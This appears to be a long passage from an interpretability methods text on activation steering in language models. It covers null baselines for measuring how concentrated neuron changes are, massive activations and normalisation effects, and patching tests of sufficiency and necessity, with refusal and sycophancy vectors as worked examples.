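Researchers still debate how sparse trained models are without steering. Tigges and colleagues, whose paper is a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In each layer and at each token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their downstream effect when their activations are above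 the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They used random-direction baselines in a separate analysis of what neurons do within circuits, but not in this pruning test.

About 8% of the expert neurons account for most of the experts' output on a given token of ordinary text. If a steering vector's effect on this model fell mainly on 8% of the expert neurons, that concentration might only reflect the model's existing sparsity.

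The figure depends on which neurons one counts. The pruning test left the model's shared expert, an MLP that processes every token, intact. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study of 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule once the shared expert is included. If all the active neurons are ranked together instead, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

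That 2.9% limit was applied to all 23 models. In each of four families of dense models, which have ordinary MLPs instead of experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about 20-fold because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
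|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Because the models differ so much, an experimenter can't borrow a baseline from another model, even one in the same family.

In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective, with their strongest activations on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In a steering experiment, the added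 vector can also change the router's choice, which replaces all of one expert's neurons with another's at once. A random vector can do this too, so a large change in a few experts isn't specific to a behaviour.

The text matters as well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the pruning result came from, and whether it would hold for gibberish, jailbreak prompts or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Steering experiments often use unusual inputs like these, such as harmful requests in studies of refusal, so the safest baseline is one measured on the same model with the same text.

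Even then, sparse activations don't directly give the null for a change in activations, because a strongly active neuron can barely respond to an added vector, and a large vector can activate neurons that were inactive. Repeating the steering experiment with vectors unrelated to the behaviour measures the null directly.

### Random directions of the same length

The experimenter draws a Gaussian vector, scales it to the length of the steering vector, and adds it at the same layer and token positions while the model processes the same text. The same statistic then summarises the resulting activation changes. After repeating this with $B$ random vectors, the experimenter counts how many of them, $m$, produced a change at least as concentrated as the steering vector's. The proportion

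$$p=\frac{1+m}{B+1}$$

measures how surprising the steering vector's result would be if it were just another random direction. The number of draws limits how small $p$ can get. Twenty draws cannot go below 0.048, while 320 can reach 0.003.

In the invented network, a random vector of length 10 shifts each neuron's input with a standard deviation of 0.31. If half the neurons are active, nearly every draw gives an effective number close to 680. The vector $10s$ gives 1, which would be far below the random draws no matter how many were taken. The gap is likely to be smaller in a trained model, in which case the vector's percentile among the random draws is worth reporting along with the raw number.

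If the steering vector produces a more concentrated change than all or nearly all of the random vectors, the neurons' ordinary sparsity and the added vector's length cannot by themselves explain the difference. The difference could still come from something common to all vectors built from real activations, because random directions don't resemble such vectors.

Most published tests of this kind compare changes in behaviour instead of counting neurons, but they still provide information about the nulls. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. Across 109 settings, the steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124. Raj also tested twenty random vectors of the same length in each setting. Their average effect was close to zero, and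 the steering vector's effect exceeded their 97.5th percentile in 105 settings. Raj treats this percentile comparison as descriptive because twenty draws are too few to estimate the percentile reliably.

Random vectors sometimes have a larger effect. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested vectors for individual languages on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in many languages. The average score was 65.87 with each language's own vector and 62.43 with random vectors of the same length. The language vectors did better in 10 of 12 languages, but a test without the random vectors would have made their effect look larger than this 3.4-point difference.

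A single random vector doesn't show how much effects vary across random vectors. In an experiment with the model OLMo, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) compares a direction meant to control an outcome labelled SOCIAL with one random direction perpendicular to it. At strengths of 16 and 32, the random direction lowered the rate of that outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The real direction had much larger effects, up to 34 points relative to the random one. But if the real effect had been 8 points, one random draw could not have shown whether effects of that size are common among random directions.

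Comparisons between layers or models need another adjustment, because the residual stream itself varies in size. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the length of the added vector to a fixed fraction $c$ of the residual vector's length:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat d,$$

where $\hat d$ is the steering direction scaled to length 1. To count as specific, a direction for Paris has to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo. The Tokyo direction has to do the reverse, and random directions must do neither.

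### Random directions with the same effect on the output

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random perturbation lies in directions that do not affect the output, at least for small changes. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that the most responsive directions they tested changed the output up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive ones. They also observed activation plateaus, where a perturbation has almost no downstream effect until it passes a certain size. A random vector may therefore stay on the plateau while a steering vector of the same length leaves it.

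The effective dose affects concentration, even though the effective number ignores the overall scale of a change, because neurons do not respond in proportion to the push. In the layer where a tenth of the ReLU neurons are active, suppose the inputs follow a bell curve. A very small random push changes about 10% of the activations. One that shifts inputs by about three times their usual spread changes more than a third, because it moves many inactive neurons past the threshold. The steering vector could therefore seem concentrated or spread out simply because its effective dose differs from that of the random vectors.

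The solution is to adjust each random vector's strength until it changes the output as much as the steering vector does. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure this change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering, $p_0$, and with it, $p_{cv}$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. For a direction $v$ and a small strength $c$,

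$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_{cv})\approx\tfrac12\,c^2\,v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, captures how sensitive the output probabilities are to a small move in each direction. If $v^\top Fv$ is a quarter as large for one direction as for another, the first needs twice the strength to have the same effect. In practice a numerical search finds the strength, since the approximation fails for large vectors.

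The search should use prompts unrelated to the steered behaviour. Luo and colleagues accepted divergences between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts. They did not tune the strength using behaviour scores, because that could push the null towards the effect under test. Raj matched the divergence to within 10% on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. This worked for about 95% of the random vectors overall but only 82% in Mistral 7B, so the null can leave out directions that have no suitable strength.

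With this matching, the real vector in Raj's study exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random vectors in 92 of the 109 settings, down from 105 when the vectors had equal lengths. So some of the apparent specificity in the earlier comparison came from giving the random vectors a weaker dose.

In one case they studied in more detail, Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28 with a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, and measured how far it shifted the model's preference between two answers. The shift was 4.23, which none of 320 random directions with a matched divergence exceeded. The random directions' 95th percentile was 2.35, but their average was 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so a purely linear response would have averaged zero. Apparently, disturbing the model in almost any direction raised this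 score. In Raj's study the random vectors' average was near zero, but that average combines steering towards a behaviour with steering away from it, which would hide a general drift in one direction.

Some neurons may respond to nearly any strong disturbance, including a steering vector. If the steering vector's change is still more concentrated than those of random vectors with the same effect on the output, the strength of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the concentration. But the matched random vectors may be much longer than the steering vector, and the extra length can itself activate more neurons. Comparing results at equal length and at equal effect shows how much the conclusion depends on which one is matched.

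### Directions made from real activations

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and uniformly random vectors don't reflect this. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) instead uses random directions that match this pattern by having the same covariance as real activations. These directions changed GPT-2's output more than uniformly random ones did. Once the comparison treated the original activation in the same way, they had nearly the same effect as directions built from real activations. Covariance therefore accounts for much of the difference between random and realistic perturbations in that model.

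Luo and colleagues included a related null, with random directions drawn from the eight directions in which the model's activations vary most. At the same output divergence, the 95th percentile of their effects was 3.84, compared with 2.35 for the uniform directions. The real vector's effect was 4.23. Again, none of the 320 random directions exceeded it, but four of 320 vectors built from the same examples with randomly flipped labels did.

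Part of the reason is that such directions can overlap with the steering vector. About 8% of those from the eight-dimensional set had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with it, while uniformly random directions were nearly perpendicular. Across all 960 vectors, those with a similarity of about 0.3 produced 73% of the real effect on average, and those near 0.7 produced 91%. These averages mix different kinds of vectors from one layer of one model, so they don't isolate the effect of similarity. But a null direction with a similarity of 0.7 is partly the steering vector and may change the same neurons, so the cosines belong next to the null results.

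The same numbers are a reason for caution about truncated vectors. Even in the Gaussian null, the largest 1% of coordinates have a similarity of 0.29 to the whole vector. Luo and colleagues did not test truncation, but if truncated vectors behaved like the others in their sample, a tiny fraction of an unconcentrated vector's coordinates could reproduce much of its effect after rescaling.

Averaging activation differences over random pairs of text gives a closer imitation of a difference-in-means vector. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made 40 such random-difference directions, each averaged over 30 pairs of ordinary text snippets. These directions inherit the covariance of real activations and differ from their contrastive vectors mainly in that the pairs do not share a meaningful contrast, such as "he" and "she".

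They used these directions to test whether models treat contrastive directions specially. For two directions, they measured how far they had to push along each one, and along mixtures of the two, before the activations near the end of the model changed by a set amount. With each push expressed relative to the one needed along that direction alone, the boundary followed

$$x^p+y^p=1.$$

Mixtures work as well as the original directions when the exponent $p$ is 2, but need a stronger push when $p$ is larger. In Gemma-2-9B, the average $p$ was 2.42 for contrastive directions, 2.05 for random differences and 2.03 for uniformly random directions. At these values, an even mixture of two contrastive directions needs a push about 6% stronger than either direction alone, while an even mixture of two random differences needs less than 1% more. Contrastive directions had exponents above 2 in all six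 models tested.

So a contrastive vector can affect later layers differently from an average of unrelated activation differences, even when the two are constructed in nearly the same way. This experiment measured the total distance the activations moved, which could reflect changes in a few neurons or in thousands. Counting the neurons that change under steering with averages of unrelated differences would test whether any average of real activation differences produces the observed concentration.

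Steering vectors for unrelated behaviours are a stricter comparison than random directions, because they also represent a coherent concept. Suppose a refusal vector has an effective number of 40 neurons in some layer, and random directions average 400. If vectors for weddings, French and politeness also have effective numbers near 40, the concentration is real but isn't specific to refusal. If all these vectors change the same 40 neurons, rather than mostly different ones, that would suggest a general response to steering.

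Shih and colleagues ran a behavioural version of this comparison with the function vectors that they later subtracted. They expressed each effect as a fraction of the gain from copying in activations from a correctly prompted run at every later layer. In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.82, while a random vector and three vectors built from real activations, all of the same length, scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the vector for putting verbs into the past tense scored 0.54 and the random vector 0.18, but the three vectors built from real activations, one of them from a different task, scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A comparison with the random vector alone would have made the Qwen result look specific to the task.

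An experimenter can also measure ordinary changes in activations without adding any vector. One way is to place two unrelated passages before the same paragraph, run the model on both versions, and compare the neurons' activations on the shared paragraph. Its tokens are identical in both versions, so any difference comes from the earlier context. If these differences are as concentrated as the steering vector's effect, the concentration of the steering effect is not unusual.

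However, the sizes may differ greatly, as they did for the vectors that Shih and colleagues used. Scaling those vectors down to the length of the model's natural changes reduced their effects to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama, which left almost no steering to explain. Researchers can instead scale the natural differences up to the steering vector's length and inject them. The sizes then match, but the model would rarely, if ever, encounter changes that large.

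## Large-magnitude dimensions, norms and steering strength

A few residual dimensions have values thousands of times larger than the rest. Steering can change one of them by an amount that is tiny for that dimension but larger than every other change in the layer. A long steering vector also alters units unrelated to its direction, because normalisation rescales all the dimensions together.

### Massive activations

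In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median in its layer. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the median is about 0.2 and the largest value is 2,622. A short text produces at most four massive activations among some 40,000 values. They occur in two of the 4,096 residual dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Some models have them only at the first token, and others also have them at commas and words such as "and" and "of".

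These massive activations hardly vary with the text. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting them to zero where they first appear cut LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five standard tests from 69% to 37%. Fixing them at their averages instead left accuracy at 69%, so they act as constants that the model depends on.

Attention uses these constants. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 at every position, even when no earlier token is useful. In the layers after massive activations appear, most of the weight goes to the tokens that have them, which researchers call attention sinks. The sinks contribute nearly the same vector at every position, much like a fixed bias.

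The values come from one or two early blocks, usually MLPs, according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. For the tokens concerned, the block's output on a massive dimension $k$ is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised residual stream, $s$ is a trigger direction and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text and moves it towards $s$. In seven models, over 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first.

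Later blocks add comparatively little to these dimensions until one or more blocks near the end write values of similar size and opposite sign. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why the middle layers don't cancel the large values sooner. The matrices that compute attention's queries and values, and those that compute the MLP's inputs, put unusually little weight on massive dimensions, although the blocks keep writing to them. When they trained models in which one of these matrices could not develop such low weights, the others still did, and massive activations survived.

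The paper's term for this, read-blindness, overstates the effect. Its scores for the value matrices imply that the squared weight on a typical massive dimension is 28% to 43% of the average, even in the layer where it is lowest. A change of a given size in such a dimension therefore still produces more than half the usual response. Later layers do respond to changes in massive dimensions, but less than the size of those changes suggests.

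Which dimensions become massive partly depends on chance. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and no two runs shared any of their three largest dimensions. Experimenters therefore have to identify these dimensions separately in each model. In one run, the top three dimensions' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99% between steps 16,000 and 143,000. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, also affects the size of these activations. In a smaller model, their peak value was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient.

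Researchers disagree about whether models need these large activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a second normalisation after each block in a 7-billion-parameter model, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 without increasing prediction error. Attention sinks remained about as common, so they don't depend on such extreme values. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) gave small models a separate, protected stream for their output, and a large first-token dimension appeared there as well. Vemula takes this as evidence that the feature is useful. However, a comparison model with normalised queries and keys performed about as well without concentrating its largest dimension on the first token.

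### How one dimension can dominate the statistic

Suppose steering changes the largest massive dimension in LLaMA2-7B by 14.1 at the first token, 40 other dimensions by 1 each, and the remaining 4,055 by 0.05 each. The change of 14.1 is about 0.6% of the largest dimension's value and a tenth of its standard deviation. Sun, Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 0.5 at a more typical position in the residual stream. If all the other dimensions vary this much, each of the 40 has moved by two standard deviations.

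| | Raw changes | Changes divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Massive dimension's share of squared change | 80% | 0.005% |
| Share of the 40 dimensions | 16% | 80% |
| Share of the other 4,055 | 4% | 20% |
| Effective number of residual dimensions | 1.6 | 63 |

Averaging over tokens doesn't necessarily help. In a 100-token text, a change of 141 (one standard deviation) at the first token alone adds as much to the average squared change as a change of 14.1 at every token.

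The first token cannot attend to later tokens, so adding the vector only to later tokens leaves the first token's activations identical in the steered and unsteered runs. If the experimenter steers the first token before its massive activations form, small disturbances can change them noticeably because the formula squares the alignment $s\cdot\tilde h$. Reducing the alignment by 1% would lower a value of 2,557 by about 51.

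The problem is much worse in some models than others. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that one dimension held 59% of the residual stream's variance in Qwen2.5-7B, 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. The participation ratio of the variances along the stream's principal directions, which gives an effective number of directions, was 1.0 for Qwen, 1.5 for Llama and 43 for OLMo. Once every dimension was divided by its standard deviation, the ratios rose to 39, 89 and 94. Qwen's raw ratio is close to 1 even though its top dimension holds only 59% of the variance, probably because several massive dimensions rise and fall together and so form a single direction.

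The massive dimensions also undermine one of the nulls from the previous section. Random directions with the same covariance as real activations should differ from one another, but in the Qwen model nearly all of them line up with the massive dimensions. The 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between such directions was 0.995, compared with 0.26 in OLMo. A concentration statistic computed from the Qwen directions would therefore mostly describe the massive dimensions.

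### Corrections and their costs

The most direct correction is to divide each change by how much the unit normally varies,

$$z_{ut}=\frac{\Delta_{ut}}{\sigma_u},$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the unit's standard deviation over ordinary, unsteered text. The shares and the effective number then use $z_{ut}$ in place of $\Delta_{ut}$.

The estimate of $\sigma_u$ depends on which tokens are sampled. If one token in a hundred has a value of 2,557 on some dimension and the rest are near zero, the pooled standard deviation is 254. A change of 1 at an ordinary token then counts as 0.004 standard deviations, though it might be two standard deviations among ordinary tokens alone. Reblitz-Richardson therefore leaves out attention sinks and estimates the standard deviations from prompts with the same format as the measurement, at the same token position.

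Standardising can also inflate the scores of units that almost never vary. Suppose a neuron is at zero except on one token in 10,000, where its activation is 2. Its standard deviation is about 0.02, so an activation of 2 counts as 100 standard deviations, and its square equals the contribution of 10,000 neurons that each change by one standard deviation. If the neuron responds to weddings and the vector makes the model write about them, the large score may be informative. But a change of 0.02 in that neuron would count as one standard deviation even if it had no effect on the output. For a neuron that never varied in the sample, $\sigma_u$ is zero and the ratio is undefined.

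One remedy is to replace $\sigma_u$ with $\sqrt{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_0^2}$, where $\sigma_0$ is a small constant. With $\sigma_0=0.1$, the wedding neuron's score falls from 100 to about 20. The constant is arbitrary, so the result should hold for several values of $\sigma_0$.

Dropping the first token is simpler and removes many massive activations, but it leaves those at full stops and other tokens. The sink isn't always the first token, so McClendon and colleagues identify it as the position with the largest activations. Dropping the sink can also hide a real effect. If steering alters the sink, every later token that attends to it receives a different vector, which may cause part of the change in behaviour. Reporting the sink tokens separately keeps this information.

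Removing outlier dimensions has a similar drawback, and it requires a rule for choosing them. That rule should be based on unsteered text, because deleting the dimensions that steering changed most would make any steering effect look more spread out. Reblitz-Richardson removes every dimension that accounts for more than 5% of the variance. The same dimensions should be removed from the null vectors as from the steering vector, and results with and without the outliers should be reported side by side.

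Standardising the dimensions and removing the outliers can lead to opposite conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a refusal direction lay within a small set of directions for moral content. With standardised dimensions, the refusal direction scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10. With the outlier dimensions removed, it scored 0.21 and the controls between 0.45 and 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the prompt format or token position in such cases, since neither correction is clearly right. The token just before the model's reply can be a better place to measure, because in Llama the outlier had little influence there and standardising barely changed the null.

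Massive dimensions can distort comparisons between neurons even after the first token and residual outliers are removed. Multiplying a neuron's change by the length of its output direction, as described earlier, measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream, but large weights on massive dimensions can inflate that length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that some neurons in the blocks that create massive activations have exceptionally large output weights on those dimensions. If such a neuron's output direction has length 1 across the ordinary dimensions and a weight of 10 on a massive one, its squared change is multiplied by 101 instead of 1. Computing the length with and without the massive dimensions shows how much of a neuron's share depends on them.

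### Vectors built from shuffled labels

A difference-in-means vector can have large coordinates simply because some dimensions vary a lot between any two prompts. To test this, an experimenter can repeat the construction with random labels. For $n$ pairs of prompts, let $d_i$ be the difference in activations within pair $i$. The real vector is the average of the $d_i$, and the label-shuffled vector is

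$$v_{\text{shuf}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i d_i,$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is randomly +1 or −1. If the prompts are not paired, the experimenter can instead divide them into two groups at random and subtract the means.

Over many shuffles the behaviour cancels out, but the differences between dimensions remain. The expected square of coordinate $j$ is

$$\mathbb E\!\left[v_{\text{shuf},j}^2\right]=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i d_{ij}^2,$$

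so a dimension in which prompts differ greatly will tend to have a large coordinate. Suppose one of 3,584 dimensions accounts for 59% of the squared differences and the others share the rest evenly. At these expected shares, the shuffled vector has an effective number of about 3, compared with about 1,195 under the Gaussian null. A real steering vector with an effective number of 3 would then show only where activations vary most.

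A single shuffled vector can still resemble the real one, however. In the sycophancy experiment by Luo and colleagues, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the steering vector. The standard deviation of the similarity was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for uniformly random directions. Using more prompts would not necessarily reduce it. With $u$ for the direction of the real vector, the standard deviation is approximately

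$$A=\frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i\lVert d_i\rVert},$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. Adding pairs shrinks the shuffled vector's component along $u$, but it shrinks the whole vector at the same rate. In 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer, the standard deviation was always at least 0.44.

If a steering vector is no more concentrated than its shuffled versions, high-variance dimensions may explain the concentration, or the shuffled vectors may still point largely along the original direction. Plotting each shuffled vector's effective number against its cosine similarity with the original vector helps to distinguish these explanations. If vectors with similarities near zero are just as concentrated, the behaviour is not needed to explain the concentration. Assigning exactly half the signs to each label also helps, because it cancels any component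 that is identical in every pair. Luo and colleagues used a balanced design in later experiments.

Directions fitted to shuffled labels can expose problems that random directions miss. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether models use a misleading hint when they explain an answer that the hint influenced. In the model with the largest effect, a direction fitted to the hint had more effect than a random direction with matched geometry in all three seeds. But a direction fitted the same way to shuffled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh also found that scaling directions to the same length does not guarantee edits of the same size, so an experimenter should record how far each intervention moves the activations.

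### How normalisation links the dimensions

In most current models, the normalisation step before each block is RMSNorm, which computes

$$\tilde x_i=g_i\sqrt d\,\frac{x_i}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

for each of the $d$ residual dimensions, with a learned weight $g_i$. The formula gives the size of the shrinkage that a steering vector causes. If the experimenter adds a vector perpendicular to $x$ and $\rho$ times as long, the part of the normalised stream that comes from $x$ shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$. The reduction is 0.5% for $\rho=0.1$, 29% for $\rho=1$ and 68% for $\rho=3$. Even neurons whose input weights are perpendicular to the steering vector change as a result.

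Massive activations have the same effect without any steering. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest values alone give the first token's residual vector a length of nearly 3,000, while an ordinary token with typical values of 0.5 has a length of 32. Normalisation therefore makes an ordinary coordinate about 90 times smaller at the first token than at the ordinary token, so a steering vector added to both has a correspondingly weaker direct effect at the first token.

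*Angular Steering* (2025) points out that RMSNorm places every vector on a sphere of fixed radius before applying the learned weights, so steering reaches the next block as a change of direction. It therefore proposes steering by rotation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares methods that restore the stream's original length after steering with ones that do not. Restoring the length cannot undo the shrinkage at the next block, because normalisation would remove the extra length anyway. It does affect later layers, because each block's output is a smaller fraction of a longer stream.

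The invented network shows how this affects concentration. Here it has an RMSNorm step before the MLP, with all learned weights equal to 1, and a residual vector of length 32. Neuron 1's input starts at −2. At first, the other neurons' inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and about half of those neurons are active. The experimenter adds the dense vector $s$ at different strengths. Only neuron 1 responds directly to $s$.

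| Strength | Total squared change | Neuron 1's share | Effective number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0% | 683 |
| 10 | 62 | 97% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 49% | 4.2 |
| Limit as strength grows | 3,072 | 33% | 8.9 |

At strength 1, neuron 1 remains inactive and normalisation changes about two thousand other neurons only negligibly. At strength 10, neuron 1 accounts for most of the change. Stronger steering suppresses the other active neurons until their combined change exceeds that of neuron 1. Without normalisation, the effective number of changed neurons would be 1 at every strength above 2.

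An experimenter can isolate this rescaling in a trained model by repeating the steered run with the normalisation factors from the unsteered run. Any changes that disappear depend on the rescaling. This is only a diagnostic, because the altered model may no longer show the steered behaviour.

Very strong steering can also overwhelm the original text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a transformer with normalisation as the steering strength grows without bound. In that limit, the steering vector dominates the normalised input to the next block, and almost no information about the token remains.

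Large random vectors can also change behaviour substantially. Reblitz-Richardson added 20 of them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 12, first at half the residual stream's length and then at its full length. The vectors pushed the model's preference between complying and refusing towards zero. The 95th-percentile share of decisions flipped was 61% at half length and 83% at full length, while a harmfulness direction added at the same lengths flipped none. Rescaling may explain part of this, but a random vector also disturbs the later layers directly.

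### Concentration at different strengths

The effective number can change with steering strength, so an experimenter should measure it across a range of strengths and plot it beside the change in behaviour, with separate curves for null vectors over the same range. When the strength is very small, activations in a model with smooth nonlinearities change roughly in proportion to it, and the effective number stays nearly constant. If the number rises or falls at higher strengths, the response is no longer proportional, for instance because neurons have saturated or normalisation has suppressed them. The vector may be too weak to affect behaviour in the flat part of the curve, so that part is not necessarily the most relevant.

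The horizontal axis also needs a meaningful unit. One option, as before, is a fraction of the residual stream's length, which *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applies separately to each steered token. Sink tokens then become a problem again, because a strength of 10% would add a vector of length 3.2 to the ordinary LLaMA2-7B token above and a vector of length nearly 300 to the first token.

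Steering at the same relative strength can also have different effects in different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering with SAE features stopped working at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model. The typical residual length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, and the paper attributes the failure to the resulting 2.5-fold increase in force, which made the output incoherent. But the coefficients appear to multiply the residual length, in which case the relative strength was the same in both layers. Layers close to the output may tolerate less steering.

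The natural change in a model's activations is a more informative reference point. Shih and colleagues measured it by comparing a prompt containing ten correct examples of a task with the same prompt with the answers shuffled. The median difference in activations at the steered layer had a length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors had lengths of 211 and 20, which gives the ratios of 77 and 26 cited earlier. They lost nearly all their effect when scaled down to the natural length.

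Activation changes in the strongly steered run are therefore weak evidence about how the model performs the task without steering. Suppose 30 neurons account for most of the change when the steering vector is 77 times the natural length. Those neurons are responding to an unusually large vector, and some may hardly change when the model reads correct examples. Comparing the neurons that change under steering with those that differ between the correct and shuffled prompts would test this. If the same neurons change most in both cases, and continue to do so as the steering strength increases, the steered run is stronger evidence about the model's own mechanism.

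The vector's weak effect at natural length does not prove that its direction is foreign to the model. Shih and colleagues also replaced the final token's activation at the steered layer with the exact one from the correct prompt, and this had almost no effect either. It produced 1.4% of the gain from copying in such activations at every later layer in Qwen, and −1.5% in Llama. The model may store the task across several tokens or layers, so that no natural-sized edit at one point is enough. The experiments covered one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

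Other tests by Shih and colleagues suggest that steering can change an answer without reproducing the usual computation. When they changed which label stood for the correct answer, the unsteered models followed the new rule, but part of the steering effect remained tied to the old label. A function vector they built for their state-tracking model produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for a direct edit of the stored state. Yet only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional space that the direct edit used.

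## Testing whether the units that change most cause the effect

Suppose an experimenter adds a refusal vector, and ten neurons account for 80% of the resulting squared change. None of the null vectors produces such a concentrated change. The model could still be refusing because of other neurons. The experimenter can test this by giving the ten neurons their steered values in an otherwise unsteered run, or by returning them to their unsteered values in a steered run.

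### Sufficiency and necessity

Let $y$ be a measure of the behaviour, averaged over prompts. For refusal it could be the logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) of a refusing first word minus that of a complying one. Write $y_0$ for its value without steering and $y_s$ for its value with full steering. For a set of units $S$, let $y_0^{+S}$ be the value when the model runs without the vector but the units in $S$ take their steered values. Let $y_s^{-S}$ be the value when the model runs with the vector but the units in $S$ keep their unsteered values. Then

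$$R(S)=\frac{y_0^{+S}-y_0}{y_s-y_0},\qquad L(S)=\frac{y_s-y_s^{-S}}{y_s-y_0}.$$

$R$ is the steering effect retained by the set alone, which tests sufficiency. $L$ is the share of the effect lost without the set, which tests necessity. *Reason to Rote* (2025) normalises its results for patched MLP neurons in the same way. It averages each term over prompts before dividing, so that prompts with almost no effect don't produce enormous ratios.

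*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same pair of tests for two different prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying activations from one prompt to the other traces whatever differs between the prompts. In a steering experiment, both runs use the same text, so the copied values differ only because of the steering vector.

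A late unit can pass the sufficiency test because its value already reflects what earlier units computed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring one second-layer neuron restores the answer because the neuron's value includes the contribution of an attention head in the previous layer. Likewise, a few late neurons may retain most of a steering effect that reached them through hundreds of earlier ones. Ranking and testing the neurons separately for each layer would reveal this.

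The experimenter ranks the units by size of change, computes $R$ and $L$ for the top $k$ units, with $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and plots both against $k$. If both rise steeply at small $k$, a few units are enough to produce the effect, and the effect depends on them. But often only one curve rises early.

### Redundant units

Suppose the behaviour depends on two units through $y=\min(1,a+b)$, and steering raises both from 0 to the same value.

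| Steered value of each unit | Full effect | Retained by one unit alone | Lost without that unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

At the highest strength, either unit alone is enough to produce the behaviour, so neither is necessary. An experimenter who tested only whether $a$ is sufficient would conclude that it explains the whole effect, but testing only whether it is necessary would lead them to conclude that it does nothing. The units and their wiring are the same in all three rows, so this redundancy comes from steering harder than the behaviour requires. Testing near the lowest strength that produces the behaviour makes the redundancy less likely.

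The function $y=\max(0,a+b-1)$ gives the opposite result. When steering raises both units from 0 to 1, raising only one has no effect, but holding either one at 0 removes the whole effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two cases as OR and AND gates, and note that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other.

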